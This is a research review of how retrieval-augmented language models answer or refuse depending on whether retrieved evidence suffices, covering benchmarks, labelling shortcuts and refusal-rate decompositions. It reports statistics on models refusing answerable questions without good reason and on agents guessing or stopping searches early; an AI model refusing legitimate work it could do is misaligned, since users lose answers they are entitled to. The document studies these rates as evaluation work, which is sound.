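| Basic prompt | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to refuse | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Comparison of two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

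Both checks reduced answers to misleading contexts by about two thirds compared with the instruction alone. But comparing answers also removed 58% of the answers to supportive contexts, so it was not much better at picking out false evidence than refusing at random. The entailment check was more selective, but it still removed 31% of the answers to supportive contexts.

The checks made the system refuse so many correct answers because the models' memories were poor and their confidence was high. Without documents, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions that had misleading versions, yet their average confidence when they did answer was 91.4 out of 100. A correct answer from a good passage therefore often conflicted with a confident mistake from memory, and the system refused.

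An extra experiment with Llama on Natural Questions supports this explanation. Using the true answer in place of the model's memory cut the loss from the entailment check on supportive contexts from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading contexts answered stayed at about 7%. No deployed system has the true answer, but a more reliable source than the model's memory might recover much of the loss. On degraded contexts the loss remained high, at 58.3%, perhaps because the entailment model classified some irrelevant passages as contradictions.

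The checks also fail when the model has no answer from memory to compare with the passage, or when its memory contains the same error. When asked to answer from memory, Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the checks barely changed its results. If a model had also learned that Anne Archer sang the song, the false passage would pass both checks.

### Why do models guess more on ordinary search results?

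The small models tested in GRAB-RAG refused almost every question with missing evidence, while the larger models tested by Joren and colleagues refused 50 to 73% of the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context. One likely reason is that GRAB-RAG's missing contexts have no gold passages and never mention the answer, whereas a naturally insufficient context may contain half the evidence, or a name or date that looks like an answer, such as the year the *Petrel* entered service in the ferry example.

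In GRAB-RAG, altering one passage to include a plausible wrong answer raised the answer rate on Natural Questions from almost zero to 63%. Suppose 30% of the insufficient contexts from an ordinary search contain an equally tempting wrong answer and the rest contain no plausible answer. At GRAB-RAG's rates, a model would answer about 20% of the questions overall, even though it would almost never answer those in the second group. Evaluators could test this on real search results by recording whether each insufficient context contains a plausible wrong answer and reporting refusal rates separately for the two groups.

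Refusal rates depend on more than the content of the passages. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused just over a third of the questions when all ten passages were irrelevant. In GRAB-RAG, Qwen refused every Natural Questions case in the missing condition, even with the basic prompt. That prompt restricts the model to the provided context and lists "abstain" as one of two possible decisions, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

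The prompt may also help explain why GPT-4o refused both answerable and unanswerable questions more often in single-passage RefusalBench than in Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled set. A prompt that encourages refusal can raise both refusal rates without making a model better at judging evidence.

Larger models can also answer more questions from memory, so some of their answers on insufficient contexts were recalled facts, not guesses. The labels differ in reliability too. In GRAB-RAG, software confirmed that none of the hard negatives contained the answer. Joren and colleagues used a model to label their larger test sets, and it apparently marked many sufficient contexts in MuSiQue as insufficient.

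## How do retrieval recall and sufficiency together explain answers and refusals?

Joren and colleagues separate the reader's errors from a lack of evidence, but they do not study what the retriever contributes to each. They did not try to optimise retrieval, and they list as a limitation that they did not explore how often different retrieval methods lead to sufficient context. They also do not define a measure that combines sufficiency with retrieval recall. The fault table and calculations below therefore extend their framework.

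### Which component is at fault?

An evaluator with both labels can put each question into one of four groups.

| All gold documents retrieved? | Context sufficient? | If the model answers wrongly | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reader's mistake | Reader's mistake |
| Yes | No | Gold labels or document splitting left a gap, and the reader should have refused | Correct refusal; the gap is the fault of the labels or the splitting |
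| No | Yes | Reader's mistake | Reader's mistake |
| No | No | Retriever missed the evidence, and the reader should have refused | Correct refusal; the retriever missed the evidence |

In the ferry example, the first row applies if the context includes the whole gold passage. The second applies if the system has split that passage and retrieved only the piece that ends at "in May". The third applies if the search misses the gold passage but finds the page about the *Kestrel*'s tenth anniversary in 1997. A sufficient context with no gold document at all is called a false miss. The fourth row applies if the search finds only the timetable.

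An evaluator who looked only at recall would misjudge refusals in the two middle rows, treating a refusal in the second row as the reader's mistake and one in the third as justified.

Readers often make mistakes even in the first row. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) gave six open models the gold context for 250 questions about intelligence reports. The best reader, Llama 3.3 70B, gave answers with at least minor flaws to 28% of factual questions and 70% of questions about risks. Mistral-Nemo refused 18% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 14%, mostly without good reason. Size alone does not explain these refusals, since Qwen3-8B refused at most 1%. A few of the refusals may have been correct, because a judge model rated about 6% of the full question set as not answerable from the supplied text, which puts those questions in the second row.

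Splitting documents into chunks can also put questions in the second row. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) counted a search as successful if any retrieved chunk came from the right paragraph. With five chunks, this happened for 83.4% of questions, but the expected answer appeared in the context for only 79.6%. So for at least 3.8% of questions, the search counted as successful even though the context didn't contain the expected answer.

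The third row may be larger than the first. In *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), vector search put both gold paragraphs in the top five for 15.1% of HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o mini judged 77% of the contexts with both gold paragraphs sufficient, and 17% of the others. These rates put about 12%, 3%, 14% and 70% of the questions in the four rows. The paper counts the 14% as errors by the judge, but some of those contexts may have been sufficient, since annotators do not mark every useful paragraph.

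### How the sufficient share affects the overall rates

Any overall rate is a weighted average of the rates on the two kinds of context. If s is the share of contexts that are sufficient, then:

Overall rate = s × (rate on sufficient contexts) + (1 − s) × (rate on insufficient contexts)

The next table applies this to Gemini 1.5 Pro, using its rates on Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled set, where 54.8% of contexts were sufficient. The last column assumes that a better retriever raises that share to 75% and that Gemini's two rates stay the same.

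| Response | Sufficient contexts | Insufficient contexts | Overall, s = 54.8% | Overall, s = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.1% | 9.6% | 50.4% | 65.5% |
| Refused | 1.6% | 50.0% | 23.5% | 13.7% |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rises by 15 points and refusals fall by almost 10 points, although the reader model has not changed and still refuses exactly half of the questions with insufficient contexts. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate might wrongly conclude that the model had become more willing to guess.

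Models that behave very differently can also have the same overall refusal rate. If the retrieved evidence were sufficient in 75% of cases, a model with Gemini's false refusal rate would have to refuse 89% of insufficient cases to match Gemini's overall refusal rate of 23.5%. That model would be much better than Gemini at recognising missing evidence.

In this example, coverage rises from 76.5% to 86.3% and selective accuracy rises from 66% to 76%. A new confidence threshold would rarely raise both, so a rise in both suggests that something else has changed, such as the retriever.

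As retrieval improves, the reader's own mistakes also account for more of the remaining wrong answers. At the lower share, 30% of Gemini's wrong answers come from sufficient contexts, and at the higher share about half do. Even if every context were sufficient, Gemini's accuracy would be only 84.1%.

A better retriever also raises accuracy more for some models than for others. When the share of questions with sufficient context rises by 10 points, Gemini's accuracy rises by about 7.5 points but GPT-4o's by only 5.9, because GPT-4o answers more questions correctly without sufficient context.

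### Why the reader's rates may change too

The example holds the reader's two rates fixed, but a new retriever can change them even if the model and prompt stay the same. The questions that gain sufficient contexts are probably harder than those whose evidence the old retriever already found. If the reader answers them correctly less often, its accuracy on sufficient contexts falls. The questions still without evidence are likely to be the most obscure, so the model may know fewer of their answers.

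Better retrieval can also change what the insufficient contexts contain. It may return half of the evidence where the old system returned none, and a model is more likely to answer with half the evidence than with none. If the new system retrieves more passages, the model also has more irrelevant text to ignore.

Demographers have a method for separating a change in the mix of groups from a change in the rates within them. Evelyn Kitagawa described it in 1955, and a standard use is to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. Applied to refusals, the Kitagawa decomposition splits the change in the overall rate into two parts:

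- Mix effect = change in s × (average rate on sufficient contexts − average rate on insufficient contexts)
- Rate effect = average s × change in the rate on sufficient contexts + average (1 − s) × change in the rate on insufficient contexts

Each average is the mean of the old and new systems' values. In the Gemini example, the mix effect is 20.2% × (1.6 − 50.0), or −9.8 points. The rate effect is zero because the two rates were held fixed.

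### A decomposition with real retrievers

Both parts matter in one case reported by von Däniken and colleagues. On HotpotQA, replacing vector search with a hybrid of vector and keyword search reduced the refusal rate of Qwen3.5 9B from 48.9% to 37.5%. The study defines successful retrieval as a context with all the required information, but measures it by whether all the gold paragraphs are present, so the groups in the table reflect recall, not sufficiency. Some of the shares are derived from other published figures.

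| Gold paragraphs retrieved | Share, vector | Share, hybrid | Refused, vector | Refused, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15.1% | 20.7% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| One or none | 84.9% | 79.3% | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| – One | 47.2% | 56.5% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| – None | 37.7% | 22.8% | 81.2% | 72.3% |

With two groups, "both" and "one or none", the mix effect is −2.7 points and the rate effect is −8.8. Most of the drop seems to have come from Qwen refusing less often when evidence was missing.

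With three groups, the mix effect is −7.8 points and the rate effect is only −3.6. Hybrid search often found one gold paragraph where vector search had found none, and Qwen refuses far less often when it has one. The two-group version counts finding one and finding none as failed retrieval, so this improvement in search appears as a change in the reader's refusal rates.

The decomposition is less reliable when a group mixes different kinds of context. Labelling contexts as sufficient or insufficient doesn't remove this problem, because the insufficient group can contain both half-complete evidence and useless pages. The rate effect also reflects more than the reader's behaviour. Both tests used the same Qwen model, so apart from random variation, the remaining 3.6 points must come from differences in the contexts or in which questions fell into each group. Both retrievers ran on the same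 questions, so an evaluator could check the second possibility by comparing refusals only on questions that stayed in the same group.

### Equal accuracy, different refusals

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their refusals. On Natural Questions with vector search, the three reader models that von Däniken and colleagues tested had almost the same accuracy.

| Reader | Correct overall | Refused when the gold paragraph was missing | Policy adherence |
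|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

"Policy adherence" is the share of questions on which the reader either refuses after failed retrieval or answers correctly after successful retrieval. It is another weighted average, so it also depends on the retriever. When Qwen switched from vector to hybrid search on HotpotQA, its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 32.9%, but its policy adherence fell from 57.4% to 50.3%. Retrieval failed on fewer questions with hybrid search, and Qwen refused a smaller share of the questions where it did fail. Policy adherence can therefore rank readers that use the same retriever, but it is a poor guide to choosing the retriever.

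As in GRAB-RAG, even a correct answer counts as a failure if the evidence was missing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, Gemma was right about 94% of the time when it answered although vector search had not retrieved all the gold paragraphs. The prompt offered two verdicts besides refusal, so guessing would be right about half the time. Gemma must have known many of the facts or found evidence in other paragraphs.

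Von Däniken and colleagues also studied which labels an evaluator with a limited budget should collect. They detected refusals automatically by matching a fixed phrase. A retrieval label is then enough to determine whether the reader followed the policy, unless retrieval succeeded and the reader answered. In that case, the evaluator also needs a correctness label. For Qwen on HotpotQA with hybrid search, retrieval labels alone provided 66% of the information about policy adherence that both labels would provide together, while correctness labels alone provided 29%.

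### Accuracy with and without all the gold pages

Giving the same reader the same question with retrieved pages and then with only the gold pages directly measures the retriever's effect. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about tables, charts and text in PDF documents, where the gold pages were those that annotators had marked as supporting each answer. The retriever returned three pages for each question, which included every gold page for 886 questions and missed at least one for 153.

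When the search missed at least one gold page, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points lower than when given the gold pages, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the search found them all. Each comparison uses the same questions, so harder questions in the group with missing pages cannot alone explain the loss.

By contrast, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost 19.9 and 25.9 points, respectively, when the three retrieved pages included every gold page. These losses accounted for 83 to 88% of their total loss from using retrieved pages. In 87% of the errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, apparently because even one or two extra pages distracted it.

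A better retriever could recover most of the 8.0 points that GPT-5.4 lost, because missed pages accounted for 5.1 of them. But even a perfect search would leave most of the Gemini 2.5 models' loss in place if it still returned three pages.

Giving a model the whole document guarantees full recall, but it does not guarantee a better answer.

| Model | Three retrieved pages | Whole document | Gold pages only |
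|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 66.4% | 53.2% | 73.9% |

Giving the models the whole document helped the two strongest models in the table and hurt the other two. The models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so some of the losses may come from that procedure.

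On tables in financial reports, GPT-5.4 often failed to read the evidence even when given only the gold pages. It scored 27.7% with images of those pages and 68.5% when it also received the tables as text. The pages contained the evidence, so a sufficiency label based on what a person can see would correctly attribute these failures to the model. Sourati and colleagues measure only accuracy, so their results do not show how many of the failures were refusals.

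### Does retrieving more documents help?

Retrieving more passages can only raise recall, but it also gives the reader model more text to search through. Muthyam varied the number of retrieved chunks on 500 questions from the original SQuAD, using a small reader model, FLAN-T5-base. The table gives averages over several chunk sizes.

| Chunks | Right paragraph found | Answer in context | Word overlap with reference (F1) | Input length (tokens) |
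|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

Answer quality peaked at three chunks, although retrieval kept improving as more were added. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the reader model or that the software's 512-token limit cut off part of the input. The prompt puts the question after the passages, so cutting the end would remove the question. Overload is unlikely to be the only cause, because with 140-token chunks, F1 rose from 0.322 with four chunks to 0.524 with five. The decline may therefore be weak evidence about current models, which accept far longer inputs.

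Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested much larger contexts in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They used questions about news articles that each need two to four facts, and required models to cite the lines that support each answer. With ten chunks, their search found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of 2,255 questions, but found every needed fact for only 19%. An evaluator who used the 82% figure to estimate how often the evidence was sufficient would greatly overstate it.

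Three models then received between 4 and 200 chunks for 50 of these questions. The share of questions with every gold fact in the context rose from 14% to 90%.

| Model | Correct answer, 4 chunks | 200 chunks | Correct answer and citations, 4 chunks | 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 76% | 34% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 74% | 26% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 66% | 26% | 20% |

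Answers improved, but joint accuracy, which requires a correct answer with complete citations, fell. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of choosing the right lines from a longer text.

The scoring rule probably explains part of the decline. GPT-5's joint accuracy with four chunks was 34%, although only 14% of the questions had all their gold facts in the context. The rule apparently does not require a model to cite facts that the search missed, because the context has no line for them. For the same question, a model may therefore need to cite one fact when it has four chunks but three when it has 200. If the rule required every gold fact, no model could score above 14% with four chunks, and the decline might disappear or reverse.

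Banerjee and colleagues also measured refusals on 50 questions about scientific papers, 38 labeled answerable and 12 unanswerable. Each model received either 11 whole papers, including the right one, or the three paragraphs from them that best matched the question. The counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are calculated from the published rates.

| Context | Answerable: refused (of 38) | Answerable: score | Unanswerable: refused (of 12) | Unanswerable: score |
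|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven papers | 7 | 0.59 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Three paragraphs | 14 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.83 |

The overall score is about 0.6 in both conditions because extra refusals lower the score on answerable questions and raise it on unanswerable ones. In tests of five leading models, all refused more answerable questions when given only three paragraphs.

Banerjee and colleagues call this "over-refusal" and explain that the search often missed the relevant paragraph. Many of these refusals may therefore have been correct, like the "over-refusals" of Qwen2.5-7B, because the retriever had not found the evidence needed to answer. Labelling each of those 14 contexts for sufficiency would show how many refusals were the reader model's mistakes.

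## Can the presence of a gold document stand in for sufficiency?

Labelling contexts for sufficiency takes a separate judgement for every question and every retriever. Several studies avoid this work by using the gold documents that come with a test set, and count a context as insufficient if the retriever missed them. This check only compares document identifiers, so it takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time.

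Chen and colleagues used a strict version of this proxy, requiring every gold passage to be present, to test their sufficiency scorer, RINSE, on real search results. For each question, they took the top five passages from a keyword search and from a vector search. They kept 3,149 pairs in which only one set contained every gold passage, and measured how often a scorer ranked that set higher. RINSE averaged 0.813 over five datasets, compared with 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.674 for the best earlier method. Always preferring the same retriever's set scored between 0.204 and 0.796, and RINSE beat that strategy on every dataset.

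The test assumes that the incomplete set is insufficient. If its other passages answer the question, both sets are sufficient and neither should rank above the other. Von Däniken and colleagues made the same assumption when they counted a model judge's disagreement with the gold labels as an error by the judge. Kochergin and Konovalov studied a more cautious version, which treats a context as insufficient only if it contains no gold document.

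### Why relevance labels are incomplete

Annotators cannot read a whole collection, so they usually judge a small number of documents, often ones that a particular search system returned. The test set treats the rest as irrelevant. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) examines MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, where 94% of the nearly 7,000 development queries have only one known relevant passage. In side-by-side comparisons, people often preferred the top result of a modern search system to that passage. A system that always returned the labelled passage first would get a perfect score, even though searchers would more often prefer the modern system's result.

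*NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a test collection for search in several languages, notes that unjudged documents can distort a system's score only if they are relevant. Better systems may find more of these relevant but unjudged documents. Kochergin and Konovalov cite an experiment in which 50% of the unjudged documents in an older system's top ten were relevant, compared with 86 to 88% for newer systems that reason about each document.

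Relevance labels can also be made for a purpose other than question answering. The assessors for *NeuCLIRBench* imagined writing a report on each topic and gave no points to information that belonged only in a footnote, though such information might still answer a narrow question.

The same problem arises when evaluators delete the gold documents to make a question unanswerable. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the gold Wikipedia articles for questions that a keyword search could otherwise answer. The expected answer still appeared among the 50 best remaining passages for 491 of 748 Natural Questions (66%) and 851 of 1,634 HotpotQA questions (52%), although the researchers had already excluded very common answers. Some of those passages probably mentioned the answer without supporting it. The researchers dropped these questions and hid any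 other passage containing the answer during the test. These precautions make the "unanswerable" label much more reliable, but only 257 of the original 2,837 Natural Questions remained.

### What happens as the retriever improves?

Kochergin and Konovalov measured how often the shortcut is wrong, using the four retrievers and 858 conversational questions introduced earlier. The questions come from RECOR, which covers subjects such as law, medicine and robotics. Each question has gold documents and a reference answer, and the collections include hard negatives selected for it.

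They ranked the four retrievers by nDCG@10. This measure gives each gold document among the first ten results a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), adds up the credits and divides by the highest possible total. If a question has one gold document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.5 when third and 0.29 when tenth.

The two judges, Microsoft's phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, labelled each context as giving full, partial or no support for the reference answer. The table shows phi-4's labels for the contexts without a gold document. Some counts are calculated from published rates.

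| Retriever | nDCG@10 | No gold document | Sufficient (false misses) | Partial | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, latest question | 0.18 | 614 | 173 (28%) | 66 | 375 |
| Keyword search, whole conversation | 0.44 | 300 | 135 (45%) | 57 | 108 |
| Keyword search, expanded questions | 0.55 | 195 | 133 (68%) | 32 | 30 |
| Expanded questions and vector search | 0.59 | 158 | 114 (72%) | 31 | 13 |

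With the weakest retriever, most contexts without a gold document were insufficient. With the strongest, almost three quarters were sufficient.

Excluding partial cases, the shortcut's precision is the share of contexts it classifies as insufficient that are in fact insufficient. By phi-4's labels, precision fell from 68% (375 of 548) with the weakest retriever to 10% (13 of 127) with the strongest. If partial support is counted as insufficient, the figures are 72% and 28%.

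One false miss involved a question about why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the retrieved document has a different identifier and the test set labels it a negative.

Of the third retriever's false misses, 41% relied on a hard negative selected for the same question. Another 19% relied on the gold document of a different question in the conversation, 14% on a near-duplicate of a gold document and 13% on another chunk of the gold page.

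RECOR's hard negatives might make it unusually prone to this error, so Kochergin and Konovalov repeated the test on MTRAG, which has no specially selected negatives. People chose MTRAG's gold passages as they talked to a RAG system. Across five retrievers and 777 questions, the shortcut's precision fell from 72% to 50%, a smaller drop than on RECOR. False misses rose from 23% to about 40%, so with the better retrievers, about two in five contexts that the shortcut calls insufficient are sufficient.

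### Are the judges too lenient?

A lenient judge could produce the same pattern. Stronger retrievers return documents that are closer to the topic, and a judge might accept these as evidence even when they do not contain the answer. All the judges also saw the reference answer, which could lead them to find support that is not there. Kochergin and Konovalov ran several checks that each address part of this objection.

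The first check was a search for near-verbatim copies of gold documents, which requires no judge. Copies appeared in 1.6% of the no-gold contexts from the weakest retriever, 6.0% and 16.4% for the next two, and 9.5% for the strongest. The shortcut is wrong about these contexts by its own standard, because the same text would have counted as gold under the gold document's identifier. But copies explain only a small part of the false misses, so identifying the rest still requires a judge.

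They then paired each question with documents retrieved for a different conversation on the same subject. Qwen3-14B labelled none of these 858 contexts sufficient, and phi-4 labelled 35 sufficient (4.1%). Correcting for phi-4's errors lowers the share of false misses only slightly, from 28% to 25% for the weakest retriever and from 72% to 70% for the strongest. The test shows that neither judge accepts almost anything, but they could still too readily accept documents about the right question.

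A reader model's answers are better evidence on that point. With the first three retrievers, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62 to 67% of the questions whose contexts were false misses, but only 23 to 30% of those whose no-gold contexts phi-4 had labelled insufficient. The false-miss questions may have been easier, however. Without documents, Qwen3-4B answered 1% of the false-miss questions correctly, but that comparison is weaker because it refused nearly all of them, as instructed, and may have known more answers than it gave. Results were nearly the same when the answers were graded by a second model that had not judged sufficiency.

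MTRAG also records which passages its annotators saw and rejected. When shown one passage at a time, phi-4 accepted 59% of the gold passages and 8% of the rejected ones. Only 1 of the 109 false misses from the vector search relied entirely on rejected passages. However, 56 relied on passages the annotators never saw for that question, so no person has checked those passages.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 RECOR contexts without knowing which retriever had produced them or whether they contained gold documents. By its labels, the shortcut's precision was 70%, 62%, 23% and 21% for the four retrievers, with each figure based on only 50 contexts. Two runs agreed on 97% of the contexts, but this measures one model's consistency, not agreement between independent annotators. The audit was also not fully independent, because another Claude model had written the expanded questions that the two strongest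 retrievers used.

Precision also fell, by 32 to 55 percentage points, when four smaller models with 3 to 8 billion parameters served as judges. These judges are too lenient to establish the size of the decline, since one labeled 31% of the unrelated contexts sufficient. Together, the checks make it very likely that precision falls sharply as retrieval improves. The exact level is less certain, because precision for the second retriever is 44% according to phi-4 but above 60% according to both Qwen3-14B and the audit.

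### Does the label become less informative or just face rarer cases?

Precision would fall even if the shortcut worked equally well with every retriever, because insufficient contexts become rare (386 with the weakest retriever and 42 with the strongest, including those that contain gold documents). Kochergin and Konovalov therefore also report a measure that does not depend on how common each kind of context is:

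Youden's J = share of insufficient contexts without gold − share of sufficient contexts without gold

J is 1 if the absence of gold identifies insufficient contexts perfectly and 0 if it is uninformative. It fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

The published figures imply that, with the weakest retriever, 97% of insufficient contexts and about 45% of sufficient ones had no gold document. With the strongest, the shares were 31% and about 16%. With both retrievers, gold was missing roughly twice as often from insufficient contexts as from sufficient ones. If the weakest retriever's shares had also applied to the strongest, precision would have been about 11%, close to the actual 10%. So nearly all of the fall in precision comes from insufficient contexts becoming rarer.

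The fall still matters because an evaluator who uses the shortcut scores refusals on the contexts without a gold document, and most of those contexts are sufficient when the retriever is strong.

### When a gold document is present but does not suffice

J falls for a different reason. With the strongest retriever, 29 of the 42 contexts that phi-4 labelled insufficient contained at least one gold document, so the shortcut counted them as sufficient. With the third retriever, it did the same for 38 of 68.

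Some of these contexts may have been sufficient. Even when phi-4 was given all the gold documents and nothing else, it found no support for the answer in about 7% of cases. The 29 cases are only about 4% of the strongest retriever's contexts with gold, so an equally strict judge could have labeled all of them insufficient by mistake. The loss of information that J measures is therefore less certain than the fall in precision. The Gemini judge used by Joren and colleagues seems to have made the same kind of mistake on MuSiQue.

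In clearer cases, the retriever finds only one of the two gold documents a question needs, or only part of a gold document, like the *Kestrel* passage that breaks off at "in May". An evaluator who treats any gold document as enough would then count a justified refusal as a false refusal.

Requiring every gold document to be present makes it less common to label an insufficient context sufficient, but more common to label a sufficient context insufficient, because one gold document is sometimes enough. No rule based only on document identifiers avoids both errors.

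### How the choice of label changes the results

A perfect reader answers whenever the context is sufficient and refuses whenever it is not, so its correct refusal rate should be 100%. Under the shortcut, its correct answers on false misses count as missed refusals, so its measured rate equals the shortcut's precision. Leaving out partial cases, that precision is 68% with the weakest retriever and 10% with the strongest. The reader would seem to get much worse at recognising missing evidence as retrieval improved. A model that refused everything would score 100% with either retriever.

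Kochergin and Konovalov found a milder form of this distortion in three Qwen3 readers with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each reader had to begin its response by stating whether the question was answerable, and the researchers used the probability of "answerable" as a sufficiency score. They then measured AUROC, which is how often a sufficient context scored higher than an insufficient one; guessing gives 0.5. With the strongest retriever, the three readers scored 0.50 to 0.54 under the shortcut, so they seemed unable to judge whether their evidence was sufficient. Under phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B scored 0.72 and Qwen3-8B 0.68.

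The shortcut can also favour the wrong detector. With the second retriever, the search engine's score for its top document reached an AUROC of 0.73 under the shortcut, compared with 0.63 for the best reader. The search score is computed before any reader sees the documents. It does well because it is a good predictor of whether the search found a gold document, which is what the shortcut records. Under phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.74. It also led with the two strongest retrievers, but not by a statistically significant margin.

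This is a reason to be cautious about Chen and colleagues' 3,149 pairs, whose labels also depend on gold passages. Kochergin and Konovalov did not relabel those pairs, so their work does not show that RINSE's lead is wrong.

Another common comparison is whether a reader refuses more often after a failed search than with the gold documents. By phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B with the strongest retriever has a refusal rate 31 points higher on insufficient contexts than on gold ones. Under the gold-document shortcut, the difference is already indistinguishable from zero with the third retriever. When the same questions are compared under both conditions, the shortcut makes all three readers appear to refuse less often after the strongest retriever fails than with the gold documents.

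Kochergin and Konovalov then listed 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report, such as differences in refusal rates between readers or retrievers. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them (29%), including 13 that changed direction. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed the significance of 25 and the direction of none. Many of the comparisons overlap, and they did not correct for testing so many, so the counts give only a rough idea of the problem's size. Still, the choice between the two judges clearly mattered less than the choice between a judge and the shortcut.

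### What should a study report?

Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging what each retrieved context contains and scoring refusals against that judgement. They advise using judges from more than one model family and first testing each judge on unrelated documents, as they did. Evaluators should check these judges against human judgements where those exist. They should also name the retriever and report refusal rates separately for sufficient and insufficient contexts.

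The shortcut is least risky with a weak retriever, but even then, 16 to 32% of the contexts labeled insufficient were sufficient according to the two main judges. Kochergin and Konovalov advise against using it to compare refusals across retrievers or to choose a sufficiency detector. A study that uses it anyway should check a sample of no-gold contexts from each retriever and report the precision. A sample of 50 can distinguish a precision of 70% from one of 21%, but the margin of error on each figure is more than 10 percentage points.

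Test-set builders can prevent some false misses by checking candidate hard negatives for the answer before labelling them, and by judging neighbouring chunks of gold pages and the gold documents of related questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* uses a string check on hard negatives, which works for names and other short answers. That check would not have caught the glucose document, because an explanation can be worded in many ways.

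## What changes when the model can search again?

In most of the tests so far, the reader received one context and had to answer or refuse. A search agent, which is a language model that writes its own queries and reads the results, can also search again. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the task as a series of searches that ends in an answer or an abstention.

When a model can search again, whether its evidence is sufficient depends on when the evaluator checks. *DRNOISE* (2026) treats evidence as sufficient once only one answer fits the true facts retrieved so far. If an agent looks up the *Kestrel* and finds only the ferry timetable, refusing would be correct in a single-search test. But if a query about the ferry's history would have found the 1987 passage, the agent has refused too early. If the collection has no such passage, refusing is correct, but doing so only after eight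 similar searches is too late. An agent that guesses, or runs out of searches without replying, never refuses.

Refusal rates based only on the evidence an agent gathered can therefore reward it for stopping its search early. Suppose a collection contains the answers to 100 questions. Agent A searches once per question, finds sufficient evidence for 50 and refuses the other 50. Agent B searches up to five times per question, finds sufficient evidence for 80, refuses 15 and guesses on 5. Agent A refuses 100% of the questions for which it lacks sufficient evidence and agent B refuses 75%, but A leaves 50 answerable questions unanswered and B only 15.

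To judge a refusal, an evaluator has to know why the evidence is missing. No search can reveal who will host the 2050 Olympics, because nobody knows yet. The *Kestrel*'s first year of service is known, but it may be missing from the collection, or the agent may not have found it. Refusing is right if the answer is unknown or absent from the collection, but if the answer is there, the agent should normally keep searching while it can.

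### Defects inside multi-step questions

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that no evidence can settle as worded. Of these, 486 contain a false premise, 317 ask for something unknown and 86 leave out a necessary detail. The researchers started with existing unanswerable questions and followed links between Wikipedia pages to add steps before or after the defect, so each question has two to five steps. The examples below are shortened.

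| Position of the defect | Questions | Example | Why it has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 216 | Which team is the most valuable in the league of Bo Jackson's current team? | Jackson has retired |
| Middle | 231 | What is the official language of the 2050 host of the games Eritrea first entered in Sydney? | The host is unknown |
| End | 442 | Which country will host the 2050 edition of the games Cuba first entered in 1900? | The host is unknown |

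The main measure, the target-aware correct halting rate, is the share of all questions on which the model declines, asks for clarification or qualifies its response for the intended reason. As with refusal accuracy in RefusalBench, a refusal for the wrong reason does not count. A run that uses all eight permitted searches without returning a final response falls into a separate category for exhausted budgets.

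Each model ran once with search and once without. In the table, "overturned" is the share of correct refusals without search that became another outcome with search, and "rescued" is the share of other outcomes without search that became correct refusals with search.

| Model | Correct, no search | Correct, search | Overturned | Rescued | Wrong answer, search | Budget exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
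| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 20.4% | 16.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 42.9% | 6.9% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 6.8% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
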